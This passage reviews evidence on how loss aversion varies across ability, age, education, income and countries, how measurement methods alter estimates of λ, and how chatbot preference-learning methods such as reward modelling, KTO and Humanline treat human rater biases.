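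The same problem can affect estimates of λ. If a questionnaire contains only bets that a person with a λ of 1 should accept, every mistake she makes is a refusal, so people who answer carelessly would seem more loss averse than others. If it contains only bets that she should refuse, every mistake is an acceptance, and careless people would seem more loss tolerant.

Careless answers probably don't explain the American results, though. Someone who chose at random would accept half of all bets, but the lowest third in ability accepted 60% of the bad ones and 74% of the good ones. The comparison is imperfect, because each person's earlier answers affected which bets came next. Stango and Zinman's result is harder to attribute to carelessness. They offered only favourable bets, so careless answers should have made people with low scores look more loss averse, but they looked less loss averse.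 The meta-analysis *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* also cites a 2009 study by Burks and colleagues in which more able people took more risks when they could only gain but fewer when they could also lose.

Studies of students have found different results. In l'Haridon and Vieider's data from 30 countries, students with better grades were less loss averse. *Is it All Connected?*, which also used a student sample, reports little relation between intelligence and any kind of economic behaviour. These results are compatible with the American surveys, because students vary less in ability than the public does, and grades also reflect effort and choice of subject. But they suggest that a rule learned from the whole population may fail within a narrower group, such as the customers of an app for graduates.

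Sex is another example. *Is it All Connected?* found that women were much more loss averse than men. The survey of the American public found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be clear.

A learner could infer little about an individual's λ from a test score. With a correlation of 0.20, knowing someone's cognitive ability reduces the typical error in guessing her λ by only 2%, since √(1 − 0.20²) = 0.98. The correlation is more useful for recognising an unrepresentative sample. If the participants in a study that estimated λ scored far above the public on such tests, their average λ is probably higher than the public's.

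### Age, education and knowledge of the product

Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, have the largest body of evidence on age, with 17,720 people in five samples. Four were surveys of randomly selected American households in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016, each with 4,000 to 4,500 adults. In the last three, participants said whether they would make an investment with an even chance of winning $100 or losing a set amount ($10, $25, $50 or $100). The 2010 survey used smaller sums. The fifth sample was 360 people in Austria, Germany and Switzerland who had recently bought a car. They answered questions about coin tosses with a prize of €6, and set prices for a toy car and for features of a real one.

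Older people were more loss averse in every sample and on every measure. In the four American surveys, a one standard deviation increase in age was associated with a λ 0.11 to 0.19 standard deviations higher, and the figures for the car buyers were similar. In the American data, the relationship held after Mrkva and colleagues controlled for 27 other characteristics, including income, wealth and retirement. It also held among more than 3,000 millionaires, who had little reason to worry about losing $100.

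Mrkva and colleagues suggest that older people give more weight to whatever they consider first, which in a bet is usually the possible loss, but their surveys could not test this. If loss aversion came from emotion, it should instead decline with age, since people tend to regulate their emotions better as they get older.

The later survey by Chapman and colleagues did not confirm the pattern. In the 20-question series, age had no clear relationship with λ, and in the 10-question series older people were slightly less loss averse. Studies before 2020 had also produced mixed results. A company that assumed a higher λ for its older users would therefore be relying on a disputed finding. It would also gain little, because age, education, financial experience and self-rated investment skill together explained only 2% to 9% of the variation in λ in the household surveys.

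The two teams also disagree about education. Less educated people were less loss averse in Chapman and colleagues' survey but more loss averse in the household surveys, where the relationship almost disappeared once the 27 controls were included. Careless answers could have created some of the relationship in the household surveys, because almost all the investments on offer were worth making for anyone with a λ of 1. But Stango and Zinman's bets had the same feature, and people with weaker cognitive skills still accepted more of them.

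The overall level of loss aversion differs even more. Only about 4% or 5% of people in the household surveys would accept an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, but 60% of Chapman and colleagues' sample accepted a bet with worse terms. Both teams sampled the American public within ten years of each other, so a difference between populations is unlikely to explain the gap. The teams also asked different questions, one about hypothetical investments and the other about small bets for real money that participants had just received. *Moderating Loss Aversion*, in FORRT's atlas of replications, reports that Zeif and Yechiam (2022) reproduced the original findings with the original questions but found no loss aversion for small sums when they presented gains and losses symmetrically.

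Knowledge of a product had a stronger effect than age. Mrkva and colleagues asked the car buyers how much cheaper a car would have to be for them to give up a feature it already had, and how much they would pay to add the same feature to a car without it. The ratio of the two amounts was λ. Buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy had a lower λ for fuel economy, but not for comfort or safety. When knowledge of a feature was one standard deviation higher, λ for that feature was 0.42 standard deviations lower, about three times the effect of age on the same measure.

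Some economists dispute that such price gaps measure loss aversion, because sellers may ask for more to avoid a bad deal. But comparing the gaps for different features within the same person rules out income, intelligence or general caution as explanations for the differences. These differences also mean that one λ per user may not be enough. Suppose a car-buying assistant learns from a customer's choices about engines, which she understands well, that her λ is 1.2. If her λ for seats is 2, the assistant will overestimate how much she values heated seats when she is reluctant to give them up.

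### Income and poverty

The evidence on income is no more consistent. In Chapman and colleagues' survey, richer Americans were slightly more loss averse, with a correlation of 0.10. When the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, education and other characteristics, the correlation fell to 0.06 and could not be distinguished from zero. People with more financial assets were also more loss averse, and this relationship remained after the controls, though only weakly. But in the household surveys, people with higher incomes were slightly less loss averse. The relationship was clearest among the car buyers, where people with higher incomes were more loss averse. Gächter (2021), a co-author of the paper on the household surveys and car buyers, likewise reported that loss aversion rises with age, income and wealth and falls with education.

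| Sample | More education | Greater age | Higher income |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, small bets for real money | More loss averse | No clear difference | Slightly more loss averse |
| US households, hypothetical investments | Less loss averse | More loss averse | Slightly less loss averse |
| European car buyers, hypothetical coin tosses | Slightly less loss averse | More loss averse | More loss averse |

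No column has the same answer in all three rows. Someone would strengthen the correction for educated users if they knew only the first sample, but weaken it if they knew only the second.

In *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* (2023), Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues asked whether people who escape poverty do so partly because they are less prone to bias. Their online survey reached nearly 5,000 people in 27 countries and tested for ten biases, including loss aversion and framing. The main comparison involved 1,458 people who had grown up in poor households. Some still had low incomes, and others now earned more than a cut-off between the national average and the median of the country's sample.

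The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten biases. In the fitted model, 64% of the Americans who had remained poor showed loss aversion, compared with 62% of those who had not. The uncertainty range for the second figure is about 56% to 67%, so a large difference is unlikely, but the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

Ruggeri and colleagues also reported no significant differences between countries in how likely people were to show the biases. That conclusion comes from models that combine several biases. When loss aversion was analyzed separately, seven of the 24 other countries had significantly lower rates than the United States. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant difference, although the comparisons are not independent because they all use the same 132 Americans. Among people who had remained poor, the model's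 estimated rate was about 47% in Canada, 35% in Serbia and 4% in Greece. The Greek figure comes from 51 people and is so low that a problem with the local version of the question seems more likely than an almost complete absence of loss aversion.

The survey was not representative of any country. Volunteers recruited most participants through social media, forums and comments on news sites, so people without internet access were missing. Almost 79% of participants had completed higher education. If education affects loss aversion, a sample with so many graduates will understate the differences between rich and poor.

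The measures were also coarse. The survey used 15 simple questions to test for ten biases and recorded only whether a person showed each one. A person with a λ of 1.3 and another with a λ of 2.5 could both count as loss averse, so two groups with equal rates of loss aversion could still have different average values of λ. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that their questions captured the biases only superficially.

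The main comparison left out everybody who had grown up in comfortable circumstances, so it tested whether resistance to bias helps people leave poverty, a narrower question than whether rich and poor people differ. Another comparison, between people who had risen from poverty and high-income participants in the same country, found no significant differences. Columbia Public Health's news release, *Economic Inequality Cannot Be Explained by Individual Bad Choices*, goes too far when it describes poor decisions as the same across all income groups. Still, the evidence weighs against assuming that poor users are generally more biased and overriding their choices more often.

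### Income differences within and between countries

In the 30-country experiment, students in poorer countries were more loss averse. In Chapman and colleagues' survey, poorer Americans were less loss averse. Both can be true, because λ may depend on a person's position within her country and separately on the wealth of the country:

λ = a + b × (her log income − her country's average) + c × (her country's average log income)

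Here b describes the difference between richer and poorer people in the same country, and c describes the difference between richer and poorer countries. The two can have different signs. In the United States, richer people also tend to have more education and higher test scores, and controlling for these weakens the link between income and λ. The students in the 30 countries were all at university, so differences in education can't explain much of the pattern among them.

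A learner with data from only one country can estimate b but not c. Suppose a company finds a correlation of 0.10 between λ and log income among its American customers, the same correlation that Chapman and colleagues found. Assume for simplicity that both variables have a standard deviation of 1, so that b is 0.10. If the company then launches in a country with a tenth of American income, log income there is 2.30 lower. Starting from l'Haridon and Vieider's American figure of 1.61, the company would predict a λ of 1.61 − 0.10 × 2.30, or 1.38. L'Haridon and Vieider's own line, where c is −0.194, gives 2.06.

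If the probabilities in the coin toss for the item are taken at face value, the first figure implies that the item is worth $138 and the second implies $206. If the second figure is right, the company would have done better to keep the American value of 1.61 than to adjust it for income.

In the household surveys, however, b is slightly below zero, so the adjustment would go in the right direction but probably be much too small. Either way, American data on income are a poor basis for predicting loss aversion in Ethiopia or Nicaragua.

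Data from many countries does not solve the problem if the learner fits one slope to everybody. That slope would mix b and c, and it would change with the number of countries and the spread of incomes in each. To separate b and c, a company needs estimates of λ for people at several income levels in each of several countries. L'Haridon and Vieider sampled only students, though in several countries. Chapman and colleagues sampled people with a range of incomes in one country. Ruggeri and colleagues sampled both poorer and richer people in 27 countries, but the size of λ can't be estimated from their yes-or-no measure.

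## How much of the variation comes from the measurement

The conflicting surveys of the American public suggest that how researchers ask about losses can change the answer. Differences in method may also explain some of the variation in estimates of λ between countries, ages and income groups. If so, these populations are more alike than the estimates suggest.

### Changing the bets instead of the people

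Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, changed people's measured λ by changing the list of bets. Participants accepted or refused a series of coin tosses, each with a possible gain and a possible loss. In the first experiment, the largest gain was either $20 or $40, and the largest loss was also either $20 or $40, which made four versions of the list. Each participant saw a randomly chosen version, so the four groups should have had much the same attitude to losses.

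A second experiment repeated the first with new participants, and a third used a more lopsided list, with a maximum of $60 on one side and $20 on the other. The first three experiments were online and used hypothetical stakes, with about 1,100 participants after exclusions. In the fourth experiment, 82 people in a laboratory could win or lose a tenth of the stated amounts. The table gives the median λ.

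| Experiment | Gains go higher than losses | Same range | Losses go higher than gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, $20 and $40 | 1.79 | 1.00 and 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Online, repeated | 1.59 | 1.01 and 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Online, $20 and $60 | 2.28 | Not tested | 1.01 |
| Laboratory, $20 and $40 | 1.81 | 1.23 | 0.93 |

The evidence for a reversal is modest, because the uncertainty ranges for the estimates of 0.88 and 0.93 extend up to 1. But λ fell by at least 0.78 in every experiment when the wider range moved from gains to losses. By comparison, L'Haridon and Vieider's line predicts a difference of only 0.45 between the United States and a country with a tenth of its income.

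Walasek and Stewart had predicted the pattern from a theory called decision by sampling. According to this theory, people value an amount of money by comparing it with amounts of the same kind that they remember. Its value is the share of those amounts that it exceeds, so people have no fixed scale for money.

Suppose a woman has recently seen gains of $8, $16, $24, $32 and $40, and losses of $4, $8, $12, $16 and $20. Somebody offers her an even chance of winning or losing $14. A $14 gain is larger than one of the five gains she remembers, so it counts for 1/5. A $14 loss is larger than three of the five losses, so it counts for 3/5, and she refuses the bet. If the two lists were swapped, the gain would count for 3/5 and the loss for 1/5, and she would accept.

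When gains go up to $40 and losses up to $20, a $20 gain has the same rank as a $10 loss, so the theory predicts a λ of 2. With the ranges swapped, it predicts 0.5. The measured values moved in the predicted direction, but not as far. Walasek and Stewart suggested that people also remember amounts from outside the experiment. Small debits from a bank account are more common than small credits, so a given sum ranks higher among the debits, which would make most people somewhat loss averse before they see the first bet.

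If that is right, countries could differ in λ because their people see different gains and losses in daily life. Someone who gets paid once a month and shops every day would remember many small losses and a few large gains. Her λ could change if she moved to a weekly wage, even if her attitude to money stayed the same.

### Whether λ itself had moved

André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from a different set of bets for each group. When they used only the bets that all the groups had seen, λ no longer differed between groups. They also simulated people who depart from prospect theory in three other ways and showed that the list of bets could make loss aversion seem to disappear or reverse in these people too.

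Suppose, for example, that a man gives gains and losses equal weight but won't take a bet unless the possible win exceeds the possible loss by at least $5. To risk $5 he needs a possible win of $10, which looks like a λ of 2. To risk $50 he needs $55, which looks like a λ of 1.1. Two researchers who used different stakes would disagree about how loss averse he is, although he followed the same rule both times.

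Walasek, Mullett and Stewart agreed in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* that comparing λ across different lists had been a mistake. But they pointed out that the groups accepted the shared bets at very different rates, as decision by sampling predicts. André and de Langhe replied in *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data* that the experiments still do not show that loss aversion can disappear, or that decision by sampling causes it.

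The dispute matters less for a preference learner than for psychology. Both sides accept that λ estimates from different lists of bets are not comparable, but a learner that carries λ from an experiment into a product assumes the estimate still applies there.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart went further and called it futile to estimate λ from risky choices. They randomly split a large set of choices in half and estimated each person's λ from each half. A person's rank in the first half did not predict their rank in the second. That conclusion seems too sweeping, since Chapman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between estimates made six months apart. But they used the same procedure both times, so their result doesn't show that a person's λ would be similar under a different one.

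Part of the instability comes from a general reluctance to bet, like the man's $5. If the model leaves this reluctance out, its effect is counted as part of λ. If the model includes it, it is hard to tell apart from loss aversion, because both lead people to refuse bets. Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, simulated people with known values of both, who each accepted or rejected 100 bets. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%.

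Asking more questions makes the estimates of λ more precise. In a second simulation, with a true λ of about 1.26, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 0.21 after 64 bets and 0.07 after 640. The second range is narrow enough for most purposes, but few users would answer 640 questions about coin tosses. The share of bets a person accepts was far easier to recover than λ. A learner can therefore estimate quite precisely how often someone accepts a certain kind of bet without knowing why.

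### What 150 papers found together

Brown and colleagues assembled the largest collection of estimates, 607 from 150 papers and 71 countries or regions. After allowing for the precision of each estimate and for papers that report several, they put the average λ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average is between 1.820 and 2.102. The usual figure of 2.25 is therefore too high even as an average of the published literature.

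The papers vary widely around that average. In the distribution that Brown and colleagues fitted, roughly two thirds of papers have an underlying λ between 1.3 and 2.6, a range nearly as wide as the gap between the German and Nicaraguan students in the 30-country experiment.

Some of the spread in λ comes from whether researchers report the mean or the median. In 85 cases, they reported both for the same participants. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people with very high values pull the mean up. A company that compared the mean from one country's study with the median from another's could find a large difference between identical populations.

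Estimates were higher in field experiments than in laboratory experiments, and lower in surveys than in choices between lotteries. Unpublished papers reported estimates about 0.27 lower than published papers did, possibly because low estimates are harder to publish, though the difference was not statistically clear. The assumed shape of the value function and the choice of reference point had little effect on the estimates.

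Together, the recorded characteristics explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates. Differences between populations do not account for all of the remaining 86%. The results cover ten characteristics, including the continent but not the range of gains and losses on offer, which had a large effect in Walasek and Stewart's experiments. Brown and colleagues did not single out the continent as important, but only eight of their 185 studies took place in Africa and six in South America.

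Other ways of combining the evidence give different averages. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles and gave 1.31. Another covered 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands and gave 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. A designer who wants a universal λ would have to choose among these figures before considering any differences between people.

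Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis also found somewhat higher loss aversion in general-population samples than among students, whereas the representative American surveys found the opposite. The surveys are better evidence about the United States because both groups answered the same questions, while the meta-analysis compares students in some studies with other people in different studies. Including surveys without money-losing bets may have raised its general-population figures. Its literature search ended in 2018, so it missed most of the recent evidence on loss tolerance.

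### Four definitions applied to the same choices

Even when everyone answers the same questions, the result can depend on how the researcher defines loss aversion. Georgalos (2024), in *Gender effects for loss aversion*, re-examined a 2019 study that had applied four common definitions to the data from the 30 countries. The students had stated the largest loss they would risk for an even chance of winning €20. On average, men would risk €11.36 and women €10.75.

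| Definition of λ | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| The gain divided by the largest acceptable loss | More loss averse |
| The value of the gain divided by the value of the loss, with probabilities at face value | Less loss averse |
| The same ratio, with weighted probabilities that cancel out | Less loss averse |
| The same ratio, with different probability weights for gains and losses | No clear difference |

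Simple division gives a λ of 1.76 for men and 1.86 for women. But women were also more cautious in lotteries without losses. The second definition accounts for that caution with the assumption that each extra euro adds less value for women, so the €20 prize is worth 14.77 units to them and 16.18 to men. The losses are worth 11.17 units to women and 11.55 to men. Dividing the prize's value by the loss's value gives a λ of 1.32 for women and 1.40 for men, which reverses the order. The last definition attributes much of the women's caution to how they weigh probabilities, and the difference in λ disappears.

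Georgalos tried a more flexible statistical method, and the contradiction remained. He then tried another formula for the value of money, and women were more loss averse under all four definitions. The students' choices had not changed, so that agreement is reassuring only if the new formula describes the students better.

A comparison of countries has the same weakness whenever the countries also differ in their attitude to gains, as these did. Nicaraguan men are more loss averse than American men by both the first definition and the last, but the gap is only about a third as large by the first. If two countries were closer in loss aversion, their order could depend on the definition.

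Some versions of prospect theory have a further problem, because they use one exponent for gains (α) and another for losses (β). If a person is indifferent between refusing a coin toss and an even chance of winning x or losing y, then

λ = x^α / y^β

when both outcomes have the same probability weight. Converting the amounts into a currency with k units to the euro multiplies λ by k^(α − β). The 2019 study obtained a λ of 1.01 from amounts in euros and 0.48 from the same amounts in Thai baht. Roughly a fifth of the estimates in Brown and colleagues' collection use different exponents. A country's apparent loss tolerance could therefore result from nothing more than its currency.

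The method of fitting the model also matters, though more for individuals than for groups. In *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches*, Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee (2025) applied four common methods to the choices of 686 people from ten datasets. Each dataset's median λ was similar across methods. But about 30% of the participants were loss averse according to some methods and not others, and a typical person's highest and lowest estimates differed by 0.76. This uncertainty would therefore affect a personal assistant more than a company that only wants a national average.

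### Translation, stakes and careless answers

Translators can change a measurement without making an obvious mistake. Walasek and Stewart cite evidence that people seem less loss averse when they choose between a bet and a sure $0 than when they accept or refuse the bet. The two questions have the same outcomes, so a translator might easily replace one with the other. Such a slip might explain Ruggeri and colleagues' implausible result for Greece.

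Stakes are also hard to match. L'Haridon and Vieider adjusted theirs for local prices, but a prize that buys the same goods everywhere is ten times as large relative to income in a country with a tenth of the income. If λ rose with the size of the stakes, students in poor countries would seem more loss averse for that reason alone. Abburu and colleagues found less loss aversion in a dataset with small stakes than in one with large stakes, but different people took part in the two experiments. *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports a λ between 1.25 and 1.45 at both low and high stakes, and the effect of stake size was small and mostly insignificant. Stakes may therefore explain some of the difference between countries, but they are probably not the main cause.

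Careless answers can look like a preference. Gächter and colleagues used a list of six bets that illustrates this. Each bet offered an even chance of winning €6 or losing a set amount, from €2 in the first to €7 in the last. A simple way to score the list is to count the accepted bets, find the largest loss that a consistent person with that count would accept, and divide €6 by that loss.

Someone who answers at random accepts three of the six bets on average. A consistent person who accepted three would stop at a loss of €4, so the random answers suggest a λ of 1.5, which looks like loss aversion. If the losses ran from €5 to €10 instead, three acceptances would mean stopping at €7, and the same random answers would suggest a λ of 0.86, which looks like loss tolerance.

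If people are careless only some of the time, their answers move part of the way towards the middle of the list. The table shows the average result when they answer half of the original questions at random.

| True λ | Bets accepted with full attention | Bets accepted when half the answers are random | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0.86 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.09 |

A difference of 2.14 shrinks to 0.91, and the loss-tolerant person now seems slightly loss averse. Carelessness can therefore hide real differences between populations. It can also create false ones if one population is more careless than another, and which population then looks more loss averse depends on the list.

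Andersson and colleagues found the same problem with risk aversion in Denmark. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis, attributes the reported links between cognitive ability and risk aversion to errors that researchers mistook for preferences. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimated that ignoring inattention in a complex but common type of task biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%. They also found that errors depend on how demanding the effort is and how much people gain from it. People might therefore answer more carefully when the payment is large by local standards, so two countries could differ in carelessness because of how much the experiment paid.

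Carelessness cannot easily explain why Nicaraguan students were less willing than Americans to risk a loss. In the 30-country experiment, the possible losses for a €20 prize ran from €3 to €20, with a midpoint of €11.50. The fitted figures imply that the average American man would risk about €11.30 and the average Nicaraguan man about €9.20. More random answers in Nicaragua would have moved the Nicaraguan average towards €11.50, and so towards the American figure, so the true gap in acceptable losses may be larger than the measured one. Errors in the other lotteries could still have distorted the probability weights, and therefore both estimates of λ.

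### Using an estimate in a new task

Much of the variation in λ thus comes from the measurement, but differences between groups that answered the same questions, such as American students and the American public, are harder to explain this way. A standard correction requires the level of λ as well as the direction of such differences, and the level transfers poorly.

Suppose a company measures its customers' λ with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, and gets 1.79, as in Walasek and Stewart's first experiment. But its app mostly displays rewards of up to $20 and fees of up to $40, and with those amounts the same customers might have a λ of 0.88. If a customer is indifferent to the coin toss for an item or a $100 loss, the company would infer that the item is worth $179 to them, while the λ for its app implies $88. This difference would come from the ranges of gains and losses, without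 any change in the customers' nationality, age or income.

Using a separate λ for each country doesn't avoid this error, because λ depends partly on the situation in which people choose. The Peruvian λ of 2.15, for example, describes how male students responded to a coin toss with a €20 prize and a possible loss of €3 to €20. A company running a Peruvian shopping app with €1 delivery fees and a €500 prize draw would need to measure how its customers respond to those amounts.

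## What existing preference-learning systems assume about human bias

Most systems that learn from human choices do not estimate loss aversion (λ) for any population. They treat every gap between what people value and what they choose as noise. A few recent methods borrow parts of prospect theory or try to detect biased answers. Some developers use language models in place of human raters, but these models have their own biases.

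### Standard training from comparisons

To train a chatbot on raters' comparisons of answers, developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, by minimising

loss = average of −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the logistic choice rule with β = 1 for every rater and every question. The formula has no term for loss aversion, for the wording of the answers or for who the rater was. In a second stage, developers train the chatbot to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

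A bias that all raters share becomes part of the learned reward. Suppose two answers give the same advice about savings, but one presents it as a way to avoid losing money, and 70% of raters prefer that version. The training loss is smallest when the two scores differ by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If the wording shouldn't matter, the difference should be zero, but hiring more raters only makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

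The second stage can make the bias much larger. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the chatbot that this stage aims to produce. The formula multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r / τ), up to a constant, where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, a difference of 0.85 in r multiplies the odds by about 4,800. A chatbot that originally gave the two versions equally often would give the favoured one 99.98% of the time, although 30% of raters preferred the other. Real training only approaches this optimum. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same amplification for biases that come from the raters' state while they work, but only as a plausible hypothesis, without measuring it.

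When groups of raters have different biases, the reward model averages them by each group's share of the data. Suppose 75% of raters in one country prefer the loss-worded version and 45% in another do. If the first country supplies 80% of the comparisons, 69% of all comparisons favor that version and the model scores it 0.80 higher. If the first country supplies 20%, 51% favor it and the model scores it only 0.04 higher. The reward therefore changes with the mix of raters, even if nobody's preferences or biases change.

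With three or more answers, a bias about one of them can change the ranking of the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that if the learner cannot see what distinguishes the raters, standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, A, C. A has the highest Borda count, 0.775, and B has 0.725. If a misleading phrase in C persuades the second group to place it above A but still below B, A's count falls to 0.55 and B's stays the same. Training then ranks B above A, even though no rater has changed their preference between the two.

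| Answer | Borda count without the bias | Borda count with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.775 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| C | 0 | 0.225 |

The winner changes from A to B, even though no rater's preference between A and B has changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that this result applies to the limiting case of unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. Real systems have few comparisons for each question and must generalise across questions, so it is harder to say whose bias prevails.

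### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues used prospect theory to design a different training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). It needs only a label for each answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and no separate reward model. The reward of an answer is how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it, compared with a fixed reference model:

r = ln(probability under the chatbot / probability under the reference model)

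The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the chatbot's own answers. Each labelled answer then has a value:

v = λ_D · σ(s(r − z₀)) for an approved answer

v = λ_U · σ(s(z₀ − r)) for a disapproved answer

The loss is the average of λ_D − v for approved answers and λ_U − v for disapproved ones, so training pushes r above z₀ for approved answers and below it for disapproved ones. The number s, which Ethayarajh and colleagues write as β, determines how quickly an answer's influence on training shrinks as r moves away from z₀. At their default of 0.1, an answer whose r is 50 away from z₀ has about 1/38 the influence of an answer at z₀.

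Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its reference point, S-shaped curve and separate weights for good and bad outcomes from prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the usual power function with the logistic function because the exponent α made training unstable. They left out probability weighting because people never see the full range of answers a chatbot could give. They proved that two widely used training methods, DPO and PPO-Clip, already have a similar kind of value function, although their designers did not derive them from prospect theory.

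None of the numbers in KTO comes from human data. The weights on approved answers (λ_D) and disapproved answers (λ_U) are both 1 by default. If the data contain equal numbers of each, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making λ_D between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U, a range they found by trial. Disapproved answers then count between 0.67 and 1 times as much as approved ones. A person who weighed losses and gains this way would be loss-tolerant or neutral, whereas Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people weigh losses 2.25 times as much as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that giving disapproved answers more weight may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

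Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained one model with several weights. The table gives its scores on school maths problems and difficult reasoning tasks.

| Weight of disapproved relative to approved answers | School maths | Difficult reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| 1.33 | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| 1.00 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 0.75 | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| 0.50 | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The setting closest to 2.25 had by far the worst result on the reasoning test. The weights made little difference on two other tests, of general knowledge and programming.

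Evidence that λ differs between students and the public, or between Germany and Nicaragua, is therefore no reason to change KTO's weights. It matters more for KTO's justification that training works better when the loss resembles the way people value outcomes. If about half of Americans are loss tolerant, it is unclear which people the loss should resemble. Good benchmark scores don't settle this, because the S-shape also makes training nearly ignore answers far from the reference point, some of which Ethayarajh and colleagues note are probably mislabelled. When they replaced the curve with a straight line, the reasoning score fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. A curve that filters out bad labels would help whatever the raters' λ was.

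KTO does not remove the raters' biases either. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when raters disagree about two answers and the weights are equal, a KTO update makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. If the majority chose that answer because of its wording, the update trains the chatbot towards the same bias.

### Humanline and the perception of probability

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *HUMANLINE*, added the probability weighting that KTO leaves out. They began with Tversky and Kahneman's curve, in which a is the probability of an outcome at least as good as a given one:

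Ω(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, people perceive probabilities correctly. For most people γ is below 1, so they give extreme outcomes too much weight. Liu and colleagues argue that a chatbot will be most useful if its training data reflect how likely people think its outputs are, rather than how likely they really are.

To imitate this distortion, they first derived a procedure that randomly ignores some tokens, the words and word fragments that make up an answer. In that procedure γ affects which tokens training ignores. They then showed that a simpler rule is a limiting case. For each token, the rule takes the ratio

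probability under the chatbot / probability under the reference model

and clips it to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss. If the chatbot has become ten times as likely as the reference model to use a word, the ratio counts as 4.48, and that word has no further influence on the update. Humanline combines this clipping with regular updates of the reference model, which replace it with a recent version of the chatbot.

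Training on answers collected in advance is cheaper than repeatedly generating new ones, but usually gives a weaker chatbot. In tests of instruction-following, chatbots trained on newly generated answers beat a strong model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as those trained on answers collected in advance. Humanline closed that gap using suitable pre-collected answers. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap completely also required clipping.

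Liu and colleagues chose the limits of 0.22 and 4.48 because they worked best, and found that small changes made little difference. The same limits worked for maths problems, where an answer is right or wrong however people perceive it. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter there because the reasoning is in human language. A simpler explanation is that the limits work well as a technical setting and do not measure anybody's perception.

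In l'Haridon and Vieider's experiment, country explained over 30% of the variation in students' sensitivity to probability. As with KTO, this weakens the idea of a typical human curve but doesn't imply that Humanline needs different limits in each country. Liu and colleagues ask whether γ should be personalised. Personalising γ would affect the clipping rule only if someone also worked out how the limits should depend on it.

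Humanline also assumes that people misjudge the probability of a chatbot's outputs in the same way they misjudge the probability of winning money. Liu and colleagues made this assumption because they considered it infeasible to measure how people perceive the probabilities of so many possible outputs, and they acknowledge that it may be wrong. One reason to doubt it is that chatbot users learn from experience what a chatbot tends to write and never see stated odds. Anllo and colleagues found that people's choices follow different patterns in these two cases.

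### Lowering β for suspect choices

Horter and colleagues correct individual comparisons instead of applying one curve to all of them. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals 0.5, and k determines how sharply β falls around θ. For example, if k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.98 for a choice with D = 0.1 and 0.02 for one with D = 0.9.

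Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to provoke biased answers. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases. For each question, they paired an unbiased answer with a biased one. They simulated human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the unbiased one.

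With the same β for every label, this 3-to-1 majority makes the biased answer's score higher by about ln 3, or 1.1. With adjusted β values, the unbiased answer scores higher if the β for labels favoring it is more than three times the β for labels favoring the biased answer. In the example above, the ratio is about 55, so a good judge can outweigh a large majority of raters.

After training on these labels, the model gave the unbiased answer to 67.6% of the CogBias test questions, compared with 42.4% before any training and about 2% after training with a fixed β. On BRU, the adjusted method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for a fixed β. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points on BRU, but with only 21 test questions this difference could be due to chance. When Horter and colleagues made the labels favour the biased answer five to one, the CogBias figure fell to 53.5%, still far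 above the fixed-β result.

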